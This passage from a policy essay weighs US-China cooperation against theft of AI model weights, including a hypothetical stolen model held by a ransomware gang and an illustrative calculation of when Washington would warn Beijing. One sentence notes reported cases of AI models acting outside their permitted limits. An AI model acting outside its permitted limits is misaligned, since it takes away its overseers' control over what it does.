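
A Security Council resolution would have the widest reach, because it could oblige every state to criminalise stealing, selling or knowingly hosting the weights of dangerous closed models, and to make companies guard such weights. This would matter most in countries with large data centres and weak laws, where a gang might host a stolen model. The resolution would have to list the models it covers, and the Council would need to revise that list often, since a model that is dangerous and closed today may have a free equivalent next year.

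The Chinese scholars favor this route. Zheng Lefeng suggests that the two powers first agree on red lines between themselves and then take them to the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. He says cooperation between the two countries is necessary but "far from sufficient", because criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Lu wants to borrow from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. His version would set minimum standards for checking open models and include a fund to help countries meet them.

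President Trump's dislike of "globalist" rules is an obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one, since the George W. Bush administration was also wary of international bodies and still sponsored Resolution 1540. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia and governments that profit from open models would have to accept it. The result would probably be as vague as Resolution 1540, requiring "appropriate" security and letting each state define what that means.

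### A stolen model on a foreign server

Suppose an American AI company learns that a ransomware gang has the weights of the company's best closed model on its server in a third country. The company calls the FBI, which asks the local police to seize the server. The police need a week, and nobody knows whether the gang has other copies.

Someone in Washington now has to decide whether to use the incident channel. Neither government has said publicly what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. California's reporting requirement is not a substitute, because those reports go to the state rather than to the officials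 who deal with China.

A useful notice to Beijing could fit on one page. It would state that criminals have a copy of an American model with strong hacking abilities, roughly when they took it, and whether anyone has seen them use it. It would list the kinds of systems most at risk, the software updates to install first, and perhaps the model file's fingerprint. It would not explain how the thieves got in, how the company found the server, or how the model works.

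Washington would have several reasons to say nothing. Chinese intelligence would learn from the notice that a model it has long wanted is outside its developer's defences, and the fingerprint would help it recognise other copies. If Chinese hackers had stolen the weights and then lost them to the gang, they would also learn that someone had noticed the theft. The company would worry about its customers and share price. Washington also wouldn't break any promise by staying silent, because the September texts don't define an incident.

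A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that a government is more likely to delay warning its rival than to never warn it. Suppose the gang could do 100 units of damage in China with a stolen American model, and that a tenth of any damage there spreads to the United States through trade and shared software. A warning on the first day would prevent 40 units of damage in China, and so 4 in the United States. But it would also raise the chance that Beijing gets the model by 5 percentage points. If Washington values keeping the model from Beijing at 100 units, that is an expected loss of 5 units, so Washington would not warn Beijing yet. A week later, after the police have seized the server, a warning would still prevent 25 units of damage in China, and so 2.5 in the United States. It would raise the chance that Beijing gets a copy by only 1 point, an expected loss of 1 unit. Washington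 would then warn Beijing, but China would suffer 15 units of damage that a first-day warning would have prevented. The same reasoning would apply to Beijing if the model were Chinese.

The best reason to warn China early, which the calculation leaves out, is to avoid being blamed for an attack. If the gang attacked a Chinese bank during that week, Chinese investigators might discover that it had used an American model which the US government doesn't let Chinese organisations have, and they could easily conclude that the US government was behind the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, considers a similar case, in which AI agents get into sensitive Chinese or American systems, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. A warning sent beforehand would be fairly good evidence of innocence, and better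 than a later denial, which a guilty government would offer too.

Washington could reduce the risk by sending the notice in two parts. On the day of discovery, it would list the urgent updates and warn that criminals may soon attack with a stolen American model. It would send the fingerprint and the model's name after the raid. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A two-part notice would protect most of that information.

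It would also help if the American and Chinese governments both reported incidents to each other. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists recent cases in which AI models acted outside their permitted limits, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot and several from American laboratories. If the two governments got used to reporting such accidents, reporting a theft would seem less like admitting fault.

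### How ambitious should the talks be?

Specialists who favour talks disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want only an exchange of technical practices for now. Experts from government agencies would meet regularly and tell each other how they test models and reduce risks, without asking for anything in return. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to give up open weights would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against bargains such as giving China better chips in return for limits on its open models.

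They also think the wrong people attended the 2024 talks in Geneva. In their account, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. They want both sides to send senior officials and technical experts.

Triolo goes further, saying the two governments could "define red lines" around several dangers, including model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase, but that red lines might come later, once the two sides have some trust in each other.

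Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy under President Biden, has the most demanding goal. He wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls, which he considers compatible with such agreements because he would handle the two separately. But after the September summit, he said that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA.

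Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research organisation linked to the Ministry of State Security, is more guarded. He favours a shared vocabulary for AI risks but not sharing model parameters. None of the seven listed measures requires sharing parameters, so excluding them doesn't rule out any of the measures. A shared vocabulary would also help with reporting, because neither side can reliably report an "incident" until both mean the same thing by the word.

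MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right to begin with measures that each side takes for its own reasons, since these don't collapse when the other side breaks a promise about tariffs. Their short list of risks covers cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable models, but not the theft of model weights. Two governments can compare testing methods for years without either learning that a model has been stolen.

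Rival powers would need to promise at least to warn each other, which is a small part of what Triolo proposes. The part about theft would be harder if it barred the governments from stealing from each other, because neither could check that the other was complying and both would be tempted to cheat. A red line against letting criminals keep, sell or use stolen weights is much less demanding. McGuire's constraints on development go beyond what the problem of theft requires, and would give Beijing grounds to suspect that safety was an excuse for slowing China down.
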